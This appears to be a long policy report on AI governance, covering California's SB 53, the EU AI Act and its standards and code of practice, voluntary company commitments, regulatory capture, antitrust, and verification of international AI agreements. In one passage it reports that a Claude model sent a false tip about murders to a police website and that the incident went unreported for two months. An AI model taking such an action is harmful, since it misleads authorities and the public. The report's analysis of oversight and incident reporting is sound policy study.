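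The legislature moved this quickly partly because it asked for less. A more demanding bill, SB 1047, passed in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 does not require a licence or let officials inspect a model before release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the largest developers it covers have annual revenue above $500 million, so one violation would cost them at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU can fine a provider 3% of annual revenue. The EU's law can also make a company do more, which a comparison based on speed alone would miss.

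### Learning about incidents from the companies

Even a fast, well-staffed regulator cannot respond to an incident it doesn't know about. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

A smaller case in the United States shows the problem more clearly. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this in October, in a report on unintended actions its models had taken during evaluations and internal use. The tip did little damage because the police system had marked it as spam. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

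The delay had two parts: the time before the company discovered the incident, when neither it nor the police knew what the model had done, and the time between the discovery and the company's report. A legal deadline can shorten only the second part. To shorten the first, a law would have to require companies to monitor their models closely enough to notice incidents, and an inspector would have to check that they do. Doubling a regulator's staff would not help with either part unless the regulator had the right to see the company's records.

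SB 53 probably would not have required a report. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Legislators had a reason to set a high threshold, since a regulator that received a report on every odd action by every model could overlook the important ones. But small incidents are often the first evidence of a larger problem. If regulators receive reports only after someone is hurt, they are in the late stage of the Collingridge dilemma, when they have good information but little time to act. One compromise would be to require immediate reports of serious incidents and regular summaries of minor ones.

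### Have governments already fallen behind?

The New York Times investigation, published on 27 September 2026, drew on more than 20 interviews and found that AI had made the gap between policy and technology one of the widest ever. It called the AI Act a cautionary tale, though many people once regarded it as a blueprint. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had not decided whether to strengthen the rules, because this could hurt Europe's economy if other countries did not follow. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) quotes one of the interviewees, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge: "there are no adults in this room." Ó hÉigeartaigh also chairs the scientific panel that advises the EU on enforcing the Act.

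A UN panel found that policymakers were struggling to keep up with AI, according to Moon (2026), in *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* reports that experts consulted by the AI Office said Europe would match the pace of frontier AI only if it became a political priority with enough institutional capacity behind it.

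There is no scale for comparing this gap with earlier ones, such as those for railways or social media, so "one of the widest ever" is a judgement. The interviews are better evidence of the gap's causes: fears about competitiveness, delayed rules, tight budgets and too few technical staff. None of these is inevitable, since governments could fix the last two with money and chose the delays themselves. The EU has been slow, as the sceptics say, but much of its slowness came from political decisions that a different majority could have made differently.

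### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

The next US law on AI could settle how much a regulator has to know before it acts. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators of AI models to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

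Evaluators are scarce, and without a licence requirement they could start work at once. Licensing would also need officials who can tell good evaluators from bad ones, and they are scarce too. But dropping the requirement could worsen the problem of companies choosing lenient auditors, unless the government checked some of the evaluators' work and published the results.

The court test is the more important provision. It would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, a reasonable concern after the confusion over the restrictions on Fable 5 in June. But the government would have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, using evidence that mostly belongs to the company. By the time it could do so, the model might already be in use or someone else might have obtained it. A lower standard of proof, or a short suspension while a court considers the evidence, would leave the company a remedy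 without requiring the government to be certain first. The override of state laws makes the test matter more, because if it proved too hard to meet, states such as California might no longer be free to try something stricter.

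## Can technical standards and company promises fill the gap?

Technical standards and company promises have filled only part of the gap. In 2023 the EU asked two standards bodies to write the technical detail of its rules for high-risk AI, and by October 2026 they had published one standard. Company promises came much faster, but most are vague, and several companies have since weakened theirs.

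### How a standard gains legal force

Since 1985, EU product laws have set out goals and left the technical detail to standards. The AI Act does the same for high-risk systems. For example, it requires companies that sell recruitment software to train the software on sufficiently representative data, but doesn't specify how representative the data must be. The Commission asks European standards bodies to work out such details, then checks the resulting standard against the law. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it complies with the requirements the standard covers.

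A company can ignore the standard and prove its compliance another way, but this is usually harder and riskier, so whoever writes the standard largely decides what the law requires in practice. But national governments and the European Parliament can object to a published standard, and the European Commission can then withdraw it, as the Commission pointed out in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

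Standards usually describe a process, because an auditor can check whether a company followed it. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties on the weakness of this approach. A company might take every prescribed step to find and correct bias in its data, Shrishak said, "and then the harm may still be there". This problem is less serious for toys, since a laboratory can test whether a toy catches fire. The AI Act is the first EU law to use such standards to protect fundamental rights.

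### Why the European standards are late

In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for standards on ten aspects of high-risk AI. According to the European Parliament's research service, they missed the first deadline, April 2025, and then an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models.

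The first deadline was probably unrealistic. The committee had 23 months, while European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The committee also started work more than a year before the AI Act became law, so it was writing details for a text that legislators were still changing. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

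The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the committee has since put strict time limits on resolving comments. In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to cut the average time for all European standards to four years. Even that would be slow for frontier AI, since ChatGPT came out only about four years ago.

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, was already available, and companies can pay an auditor to certify that they meet it. But the Commission ruled that it could not serve as the AI Act's quality management standard, because the two have fundamentally different aims and definitions of "risk". ISO's management standards deal mainly with risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. A certificate shows that a company has a system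 for managing its AI, but not that any particular model is safe.

### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who said they were involved in the AI committee. Of these, 55% worked for companies (54 people) or consultancies (24), 16% came from universities and think tanks, and 9% came from civil society.

The European Commission replied in January 2025 that the committee had more than 200 registered experts, and accepted that industry "still represents the majority of participants". A year later it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half, citing a questionnaire the committee launched in March 2025. The membership may have changed, or people outside industry may have been more willing to answer. Some consultants may also have called themselves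 independent. The Commission cannot tell which explanation is right, because its list of members does not show who employs them.

Headcounts may also be a poor guide to influence. A company with offices in several EU countries can join several national delegations. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who made similar points and turned out to "have the same line manager". However, an organisation representing small businesses leads the working group for the risk management standard, and the EU pays consumer groups and trade unions to take part in standard-setting.

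The secrecy makes all this hard to check. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman's letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* raised the lack of public access to the committee's agendas, minutes and membership. On 27 November, the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). Publishing each expert's employer and each consultant's clients would take little effort and would show whether the campaigners are right.

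### The EU's code of practice

The EU relies on a code of practice for general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted it in under a year, with comments from companies, academics and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. More than two dozen companies signed within weeks, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act.

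Two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all signatories that provide general-purpose models. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. It requires a company to write a safety framework and assess four risks in particular: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and send the AI Office a report on each new model. It must also bring in outside evaluators, unless it can show that the model is similar to one already found safe or it cannot find anyone qualified. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

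The AI Office checks this mainly by reading what companies send and asking questions, though it can also demand access to a model. The Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, not for breaking the code itself, though it can consider the company's commitments under the code when it sets the fine. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code gives no presumption of conformity. Companies that don't sign the code, such as Meta, have the same legal duties but must show in some other way that they meet them.

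The code is therefore somewhere between a promise and a law. Companies choose whether to sign, but a signatory that ignores it has to explain itself to a regulator that can impose fines. This is close to what the Delphi panel wanted when it rejected self-regulation but valued standards written with industry.

### The White House promises of 2023

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

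The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The individual indicators are more informative than the averages:

| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Test for all the risks listed in the commitments | 2 |
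| Have a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did best where keeping a promise was easy or good for business. For example, every company has a commercial reason to advertise what its models can do, and all 16 met the forum indicator by belonging to the same government consortium.

One of the worst results was for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and that a thief could copy. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be right, because eleven companies scored zero and the other five scored at most 66.7%, so the average cannot be above 21%.

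A company with a low score may still have kept its promises. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence that they had acted, and companies have good reasons to keep their security measures secret. Some of the 16 companies also mostly use other companies' models and have few model weights of their own to protect. But the scoring was generous in one respect, because a company could earn a point for one constructive step even if it was doing something else that undermined that step.

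The scores also don't show whether the promises changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The members may have been doing more safety work than the others before they signed. To find out, researchers would need to know what each company was doing before July 2023.

The Trump administration later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but it did not cancel the commitments. The companies had promised to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now regulate some of those issues.

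### The Seoul promises of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Twenty companies eventually signed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them had published no framework, including all three Chinese signatories. In a later count, the number is six, but IBM and Samsung appear on neither its list of companies with frameworks nor its list of those without.

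That later count comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the non-profit SaferAI. The paper scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere 8%, and the median was 18%. These figures can't be compared with the White House scores, because the paper assessed what companies had promised, not whether they had kept those promises.

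A company that copied the best practice among its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so the low scores don't come only from holding a young industry to the standards of nuclear power. The gap between the median and best practice was widest in risk governance, which includes who can stop a release and who audits the decision. Banks and airlines solved many of these problems long ago, so AI companies could adopt their methods without waiting for new research. But nobody yet has good methods for measuring some of the risks, and even the best practice on risk analysis scored only 39%.

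SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, so G42's ranking warrants some caution. Companies also earn points for having a process on paper, even a badly designed one.

### Which frameworks became weaker

xAI's framework changed the most clearly. In February 2025 a draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards, but the August version said only that xAI "may" give outsiders fuller versions of its publications. The draft had also set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, which the final version removed. In July, between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, whose performance on cyber tests exceeded the limits in the draft.

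In 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks its framework tracks, but it also made several thresholds less precise. The company can now justify releasing a model by comparing the model's added risk with that of its competitors' models. OpenAI's 2025 revision similarly lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI also dropped an earlier commitment to a team that would look for new kinds of risk.

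These provisions are understandable for a single company, because its restraint may achieve little if an equally dangerous model is already on the market. But if every company measures itself against the others, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. Stelling and colleagues had scored the previous version of its policy at 34%, so that score does not reflect the change. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace, and it added regular public risk reports and a published safety roadmap. Stelling and colleagues credit the company with explaining its reasons at length. The new version is more transparent, but it drops the promise that demanded the most of Anthropic and was most likely to break under competitive pressure.

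Companies sometimes voluntarily show restraint against their commercial interests, as Anthropic did when it held back its Mythos model. But that decision covered one model, and outsiders could not have relied on it in advance.

### Can outsiders hold companies to their promises?

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that companies pay outsiders to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks, which is often unclear. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to such reviews. But in the version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, the reviews covered only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked.

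SB 53 goes further by letting California seek a fine when a large developer breaks its own framework. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. For example, a company's lawyer will probably suggest changing "we will notify the authorities immediately" to "we may notify". The EU's code deals with this better, because it specifies what a framework has to contain.

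### What these tools do well

Governments can obtain promises from companies faster than they can pass laws. The White House obtained its first commitments four months after the release of GPT-4, when the EU was still negotiating its law. Formal standards take six years to develop on average, which weakens the case for recommending them because laws are slow.

Standards are more likely to reflect technical knowledge. Companies did best on the White House commitment to mark AI-generated images and sound so that people can trace their origin. Half of the 16 companies passed automatically or nearly so because they made no models that generate images or sound, but the other eight still averaged 84%. Many of those eight used the same technical standard, developed by an industry coalition, and six of the eight sat on the coalition's steering committee. The companies that helped develop the standard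 also followed it, probably because marking content costs little and works better when everyone does it the same way.

Promises and standards can also cross borders more easily than laws. The Seoul commitments brought together companies from the United States, China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates without any parliament ratifying them. But wide reach matters less if signatories don't follow through, and some have not published the frameworks they promised. An international standard that is acceptable everywhere may also not do what a particular jurisdiction's law requires, as the EU found with ISO/IEC 42001.

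### How companies can capture the rules

Companies have to take part in writing technical rules because they know the most about the technology, but this gives them a chance to bend the rules in their favour. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to frontier AI.

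Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. The more common fear is that large companies will use strict licensing to keep out competitors. The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting as the channel of influence, in 15 of the 17 interviews. A company that shapes which problems people discuss may never need to fight a particular rule. On standards committees, companies can do this by arriving with a draft. Shrishak explained that the work often starts from an empty page, so companies that already have an internal policy can "set the frame".

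Advocacy, which includes **lobbying**, came up in 13 interviews. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in US politics, counted 648 companies lobbying on AI in 2024, up from 458. Corporate Europe Observatory estimated in 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year lobbying EU institutions, a third more than two years earlier. These totals cover lobbying on much more than safety rules, and they don't show what the money achieved. Companies also disagree about regulation. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, while much of the industry opposed state regulation.

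Experts in nine interviews mentioned **information** as a channel of influence. A regulator that depends on a company's own tests sees the risks the company chose to measure. Ten experts also mentioned influence over academics, for instance through research funding. This matters because governments turn to academics for a second opinion. Independent testing would weaken both channels, so a government that builds its own technical capacity also protects itself against capture.

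The **movement of staff** between companies and government can create conflicts of interest, though it was not among the six channels that the experts named most often. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) describes a complaint by four civil society organisations, which alleged a conflict of interest in the Commission's appointment of a special envoy for industrial AI. A ban on hiring from industry would be a poor solution, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Disclosure rules and waiting periods would do less damage to a regulator already short of specialists.

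The interviews show how informed people think capture happens, but not how much of it has happened. A weak rule isn't proof of capture either, since legislators may have honestly decided that a stricter one would do more harm than good. Better evidence would be a draft that changed after private meetings with companies, with no public explanation.

### When cooperation on safety looks like a cartel

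If competition pushes companies to weaken their promises, they could try to agree on shared limits. US antitrust law makes this risky. It prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint decision to delay new models could look like a cartel restricting supply. A safety motive may not protect the companies, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

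On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. According to the Associated Press, they accused the companies' leaders of making an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Similar public statements alone do not prove an agreement, so the subscribers will probably need more evidence. But even a weak case can make companies' lawyers nervous about safety talks.

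The companies disagree about how much this matters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for such talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. How much it matters may depend on the kind of cooperation. Sharing a test method or warning a competitor about a security flaw carries much less legal risk than a joint pause, because each company remains free to release what it likes. In 2014 the US antitrust authorities said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems, and they could say something similar about AI safety.

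Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in November 2026 preferred this approach, opposing a formal exemption but welcoming guidance from regulators. They have reason to be careful, because companies can use safety rules against competitors. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1988, makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring had packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down a plastic alternative. An exemption for AI companies could protect similar conduct unless Congress drafted it narrowly.

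Companies can learn from guidance what the authorities will do, but guidance does not stop private plaintiffs like the chatbot subscribers from suing. A law requiring every frontier developer to meet the same safety conditions would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would not need to make agreements with one another.

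## Could an international agreement on advanced AI work?

An international agreement could probably limit the largest AI training runs, because these need thousands of specialised chips that are hard to hide. Better algorithms, small projects and the use of existing models would be much harder to control. Engineers have not yet built much of the equipment that inspectors would need, and it is unclear who could punish the United States or China for cheating. By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to discuss AI and to set up a channel for incidents, but they had not agreed to slow AI development.

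### Why states race when they would prefer restraint

Suppose two rival states, A and B, can each either restrain their AI development or race. The invented numbers below show how much each state values each outcome, with A's value first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 20, 20 | −10, 30 |
| **A races** | 30, −10 | 5, 5 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint, which is worth 20 to each, to a race, which is worth 5 to each. But if B holds back, A gets 30 by racing and 20 by holding back. If B races, A gets 5 by racing and −10 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 5 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

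*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, describes the risks to a state that holds back on AI development alone. That state could fall behind its rivals and still suffer the harm it wanted to avoid, for instance if another country's uncontrolled AI causes damage worldwide.

The example changes if A and B both believe that the winner might lose control of its own AI. They might then value winning at 15 instead of 30. Each would prefer restraint as long as the other also held back, and would need only good evidence that the other was doing so. The difficulty of an agreement therefore depends partly on what governments believe about AI, as well as on how much they trust each other.

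### When cheating does not pay

An agreement can make racing less attractive by adding a penalty. Cheating does not pay when:

**chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating**

In the example, A gets 30 instead of 20 if it races secretly while B restrains itself, a gain of 10. If the penalty is 40, the chance of detection must exceed 25% to deter A, because at 25% the expected penalty only equals the gain. This assumes that A keeps its gain even if caught. If B could catch A early enough to cancel the gain, any chance above 20% would be enough.

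The chance of detection that an agreement needs can rise quickly when the other terms change:

| Situation | Gain | Penalty | Detection must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| A thinks there is an even chance that B is cheating | 12.5 | 40 | 31% |
| Better algorithms double the value of a secret project | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| A expects other states to apply only half the penalty | 10 | 20 | 50% |
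| A expects a decisive advantage over B | 50 | 40 | Even certain detection is not enough |

Distrust raises the gain because racing also protects A against a cheating rival. If B is racing, A gains 15 by racing too, and 12.5 is halfway between that and the original 10. Distrust can also weaken the penalty if A doubts that other states would apply it.

Secrecy lowers the actual chance of detection. If state A hides a data centre and cuts that chance from 30% to 15%, the expected loss from cheating falls from 12 to 6, which is again less than the gain. Algorithmic progress lets a state get more from the same chips, which increases the gain from cheating, or get the same result from fewer chips, which makes cheating easier to hide.

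False alarms also weaken an agreement. Suppose that the penalty for cheating is 40, and that inspectors catch 30% of cheats but also wrongly accuse 10% of honest states. The average penalty is then 12 for a state that cheats and 4 for an honest one. The difference is only 8, so a gain of 10 is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

The penalty for cheating may be the hardest term to increase. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that many proposals rely on sanctions or on referring violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. In Finke's pessimistic scenario, the main deterrent for great powers is the damage cheating would do to their reputations. The other side could also threaten to resume the AI race, but this would deter cheating only if that side could still catch up.

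### What inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that people do not yet understand the dangers of AI well enough for an agreement to ban dangerous AI directly, though that would be ideal. It proposes instead to check that nobody is using AI chips for large training runs. Inspectors would first exclude computers too weak for such a run, such as home computers, and then check the rest.

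Baker and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 18 experts to work out how such checks might operate. They considered only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would have two jobs. They would confirm that the work a state declares matches what its chips actually did, and they would look for work it has not declared, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. Baker and colleagues propose six ways to do this:

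| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a record of their work for confidential analysis | States may not trust the chips' suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The best versions need new hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Inspectors estimate the total computing done and repeat samples of the declared work | The analysis needs separate computers that both sides trust |
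| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Only a few loyal people may know |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies look for hidden projects | Other states cannot easily check the evidence |

Several weak methods can add up to a useful chance of detection. If all six worked independently and each had a 5% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be about 26%, just above the 25% in the starting case. In practice they would not be fully independent, because a government that can frighten whistleblowers into silence can also coach its staff for interviews.

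Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every practical problem they identified, but many of the devices do not exist or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. They expect states could get round the chip features, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, so an agreement signed soon would have to rely heavily on them and on spying. These methods probably work worst in the most secretive states.

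Inspection also carries risks. A badly designed device could leak a company's models to a rival country, and whoever controlled a system that could switch off chips would have great power. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting inspections to the largest projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

### What would escape inspection

Better algorithms can make a limit on chips obsolete, and power meters cannot detect them, since an algorithm may begin as an idea in one researcher's head. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10,000 chips today and better methods halve this number every year. After four years it would need only 625, fewer than the thousands that Baker and colleagues assume inspectors would look for. Countries in an agreement would have to keep lowering the limit and inspecting smaller data centres, which would make the agreement more intrusive and more expensive.

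Finke points out that AI models would still improve under a limit on computing power, through better methods and better training data. A limit could provide more time, but it would not guarantee that AI stayed below a particular level of capability.

Baker and colleagues deliberately exempt **small training runs** to spare ordinary researchers and businesses. This is reasonable as long as the most dangerous systems need enormous resources, but it leaves a serious gap if they don't.

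**Use** is partly open to inspection. Serving a model to millions of people takes many chips, so inspectors could monitor it much as they would a training run. But a small military or hacking unit might need relatively few chips to run a finished model. An agreement on training would also do little to restrict models that already exist.

### A nuclear agency and treaty for AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes AI equivalents of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and in return get access to peaceful nuclear technology.

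Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would help countries share the benefits of AI and check that national regulators apply common safeguards. It would begin with joint model testing and later try out inspections of data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement would let countries import the most advanced chips only if they met the agency's requirements. To prevent smuggling, a register would list each chip's unique number, and auditors would make random checks.

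Chatham House, a British think tank, published an objection to the nuclear model in 2023. Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium and plutonium, which are physical and measurable. AI is largely software, which people can copy and use for almost any purpose, so an AI agency would have no obvious material to count.

Belfield replies that inspectors could count chips. Each type of equipment on one international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies. On this measure, AI production is easier to control than nuclear production. But Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

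The reply is more convincing for controlling the development of frontier models than for stopping their spread. A stolen model, unlike stolen uranium, can be copied any number of times. An AI agency would therefore need strict security at the companies, because inspectors could do little once a model had leaked.

The chip agreement also depends on countries wanting the chips on offer. In November 2026 the United States tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, describes few Chinese orders for the best Nvidia chip that China could still buy under licence, as China tries to build its own. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, thought China was probably many years behind in chips. If so, access to American chips could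 still be a valuable reward for joining an agreement, but the United States would have to offer chips that it now withholds. The reward would lose its value if China caught up.

Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build. States can move faster after a shock. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as events that led even rivals to cooperate. An AI disaster might have the same effect, but negotiators could respond quickly only if engineers had already developed ways to verify an agreement.

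### How an agreement would end

Limits on AI would also delay its benefits, so before signing, governments will want to know when the limits would end. Finke examined earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none specified what the parties had to achieve before the whole agreement lapsed. Most of their exit clauses deal with countries that want to leave early.

Finke imagines an agreement in which China and the members of NATO limit the computing power used to train a model, and considers several conditions for raising the limit:

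- **A fixed date** is easy to check, but it may arrive before AI is safe. Companies could also spend the waiting period preparing to speed up.
- **Approval by an expert council** would follow the real risk more closely, but governments may not want to give outsiders that decision.
- **A period without AI accidents** would be weak evidence, because systems built under the limit may be much safer than those that would follow. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an accident deliberately.
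- **A joint international AI project** would reduce the pressure to race, but it would need a level of cooperation that may have no precedent.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to propose the conditions. The conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe disruption to society and AI that escapes control. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end.

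A country could also withdraw on four months' notice after an extraordinary event, such as an outsider starting to catch up. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. About seven in ten of the 86 agreements in an earlier study required longer notice. A longer period would make this agreement more stable, but countries that feared an outsider might then refuse to sign.

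The main weakness of this plan is that a country could end the limit by rejecting every proposed condition and then refusing an extension. Finke suggests that a smaller group of signatories could decide instead. The United States and China would probably each insist on joining that group, so either could still block an agreement on the conditions.

### Do treaties usually work?

Most treaties that researchers have studied did not achieve their aims. Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first systematic review of the evidence in 2022. According to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, the team found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties and statistically combined the results of the 82 better-quality ones.

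Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall. Studies even linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to an increase in child labour, perhaps because repressive governments won diplomatic credit for signing it and faced few consequences for breaking it.

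Enforcement was the only design choice that seemed to help treaties outside trade and finance. Poirier and Hoffman use the term for measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no clear difference. This fits the compliance condition, since even certain detection does not deter a state if the penalty is close to zero. Much of the technical work on AI agreements is about improving detection, but the treaty evidence suggests that negotiators should give as much attention to penalties.

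Trade treaties may work better because they are easier to enforce. A country harmed by a broken trade promise can raise its own tariffs in response. An AI agreement could work similarly, by making access to chips, cloud computing or markets depend on compliance, much as Belfield proposes.

The review is limited evidence about AI agreements for three reasons. It covered only treaties between more than two countries, which excludes the nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union and would also exclude a US-China deal. As Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge, a treaty may show no measurable effect because nobody has studied it well enough. And states may accept strong enforcement mainly where they already intend to comply, in which case adding it to another treaty would help less than the results suggest.

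The review does give some support to starting small. Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have weaker effects, perhaps because negotiators diluted the text until everyone could accept it. Studies also found larger effects around the time of signing than after a treaty came into force. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave. If they are right, even talks that produce no binding rules could do some good.

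### Ozone and nuclear weapons

The poor average hides some successes. *Lessons for COP30*, an article from the environmental news site Earth.Org, credits the Montreal Protocol with phasing out 98% of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Arms control has a more mixed record:

| Agreement | What it limited | Means of checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Size and guns of warships | No inspections | Several parties broke the rules or their spirit, and Japan withdrew |
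| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Missile defences | Mainly satellites | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Ozone-depleting chemicals | National reports on production and trade | Almost complete phase-out |
| START (1991) and New START (2010) | Long-range nuclear weapons | Inspections, data exchanges and satellites | Large cuts, but Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023, and the treaty has now expired |

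Andrew Lensen, an AI lecturer at Victoria University of Wellington, explains in Tribe (2026), *Should we put the brakes on AI?*, why the Montreal Protocol on ozone succeeded. Industry had a clear alternative to the harmful chemicals, and acting cost much less than acting on climate change does. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, which gave them a reason to join.

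A company that stops developing frontier AI cannot switch to a safer product that does the same job for a similar price. If safety research showed developers how to make very capable systems reliably safe at little extra cost, an agreement to use those methods would be much more like the Montreal Protocol. Until then, states that agree to limit AI would have to give up something they value, as they do in arms control.

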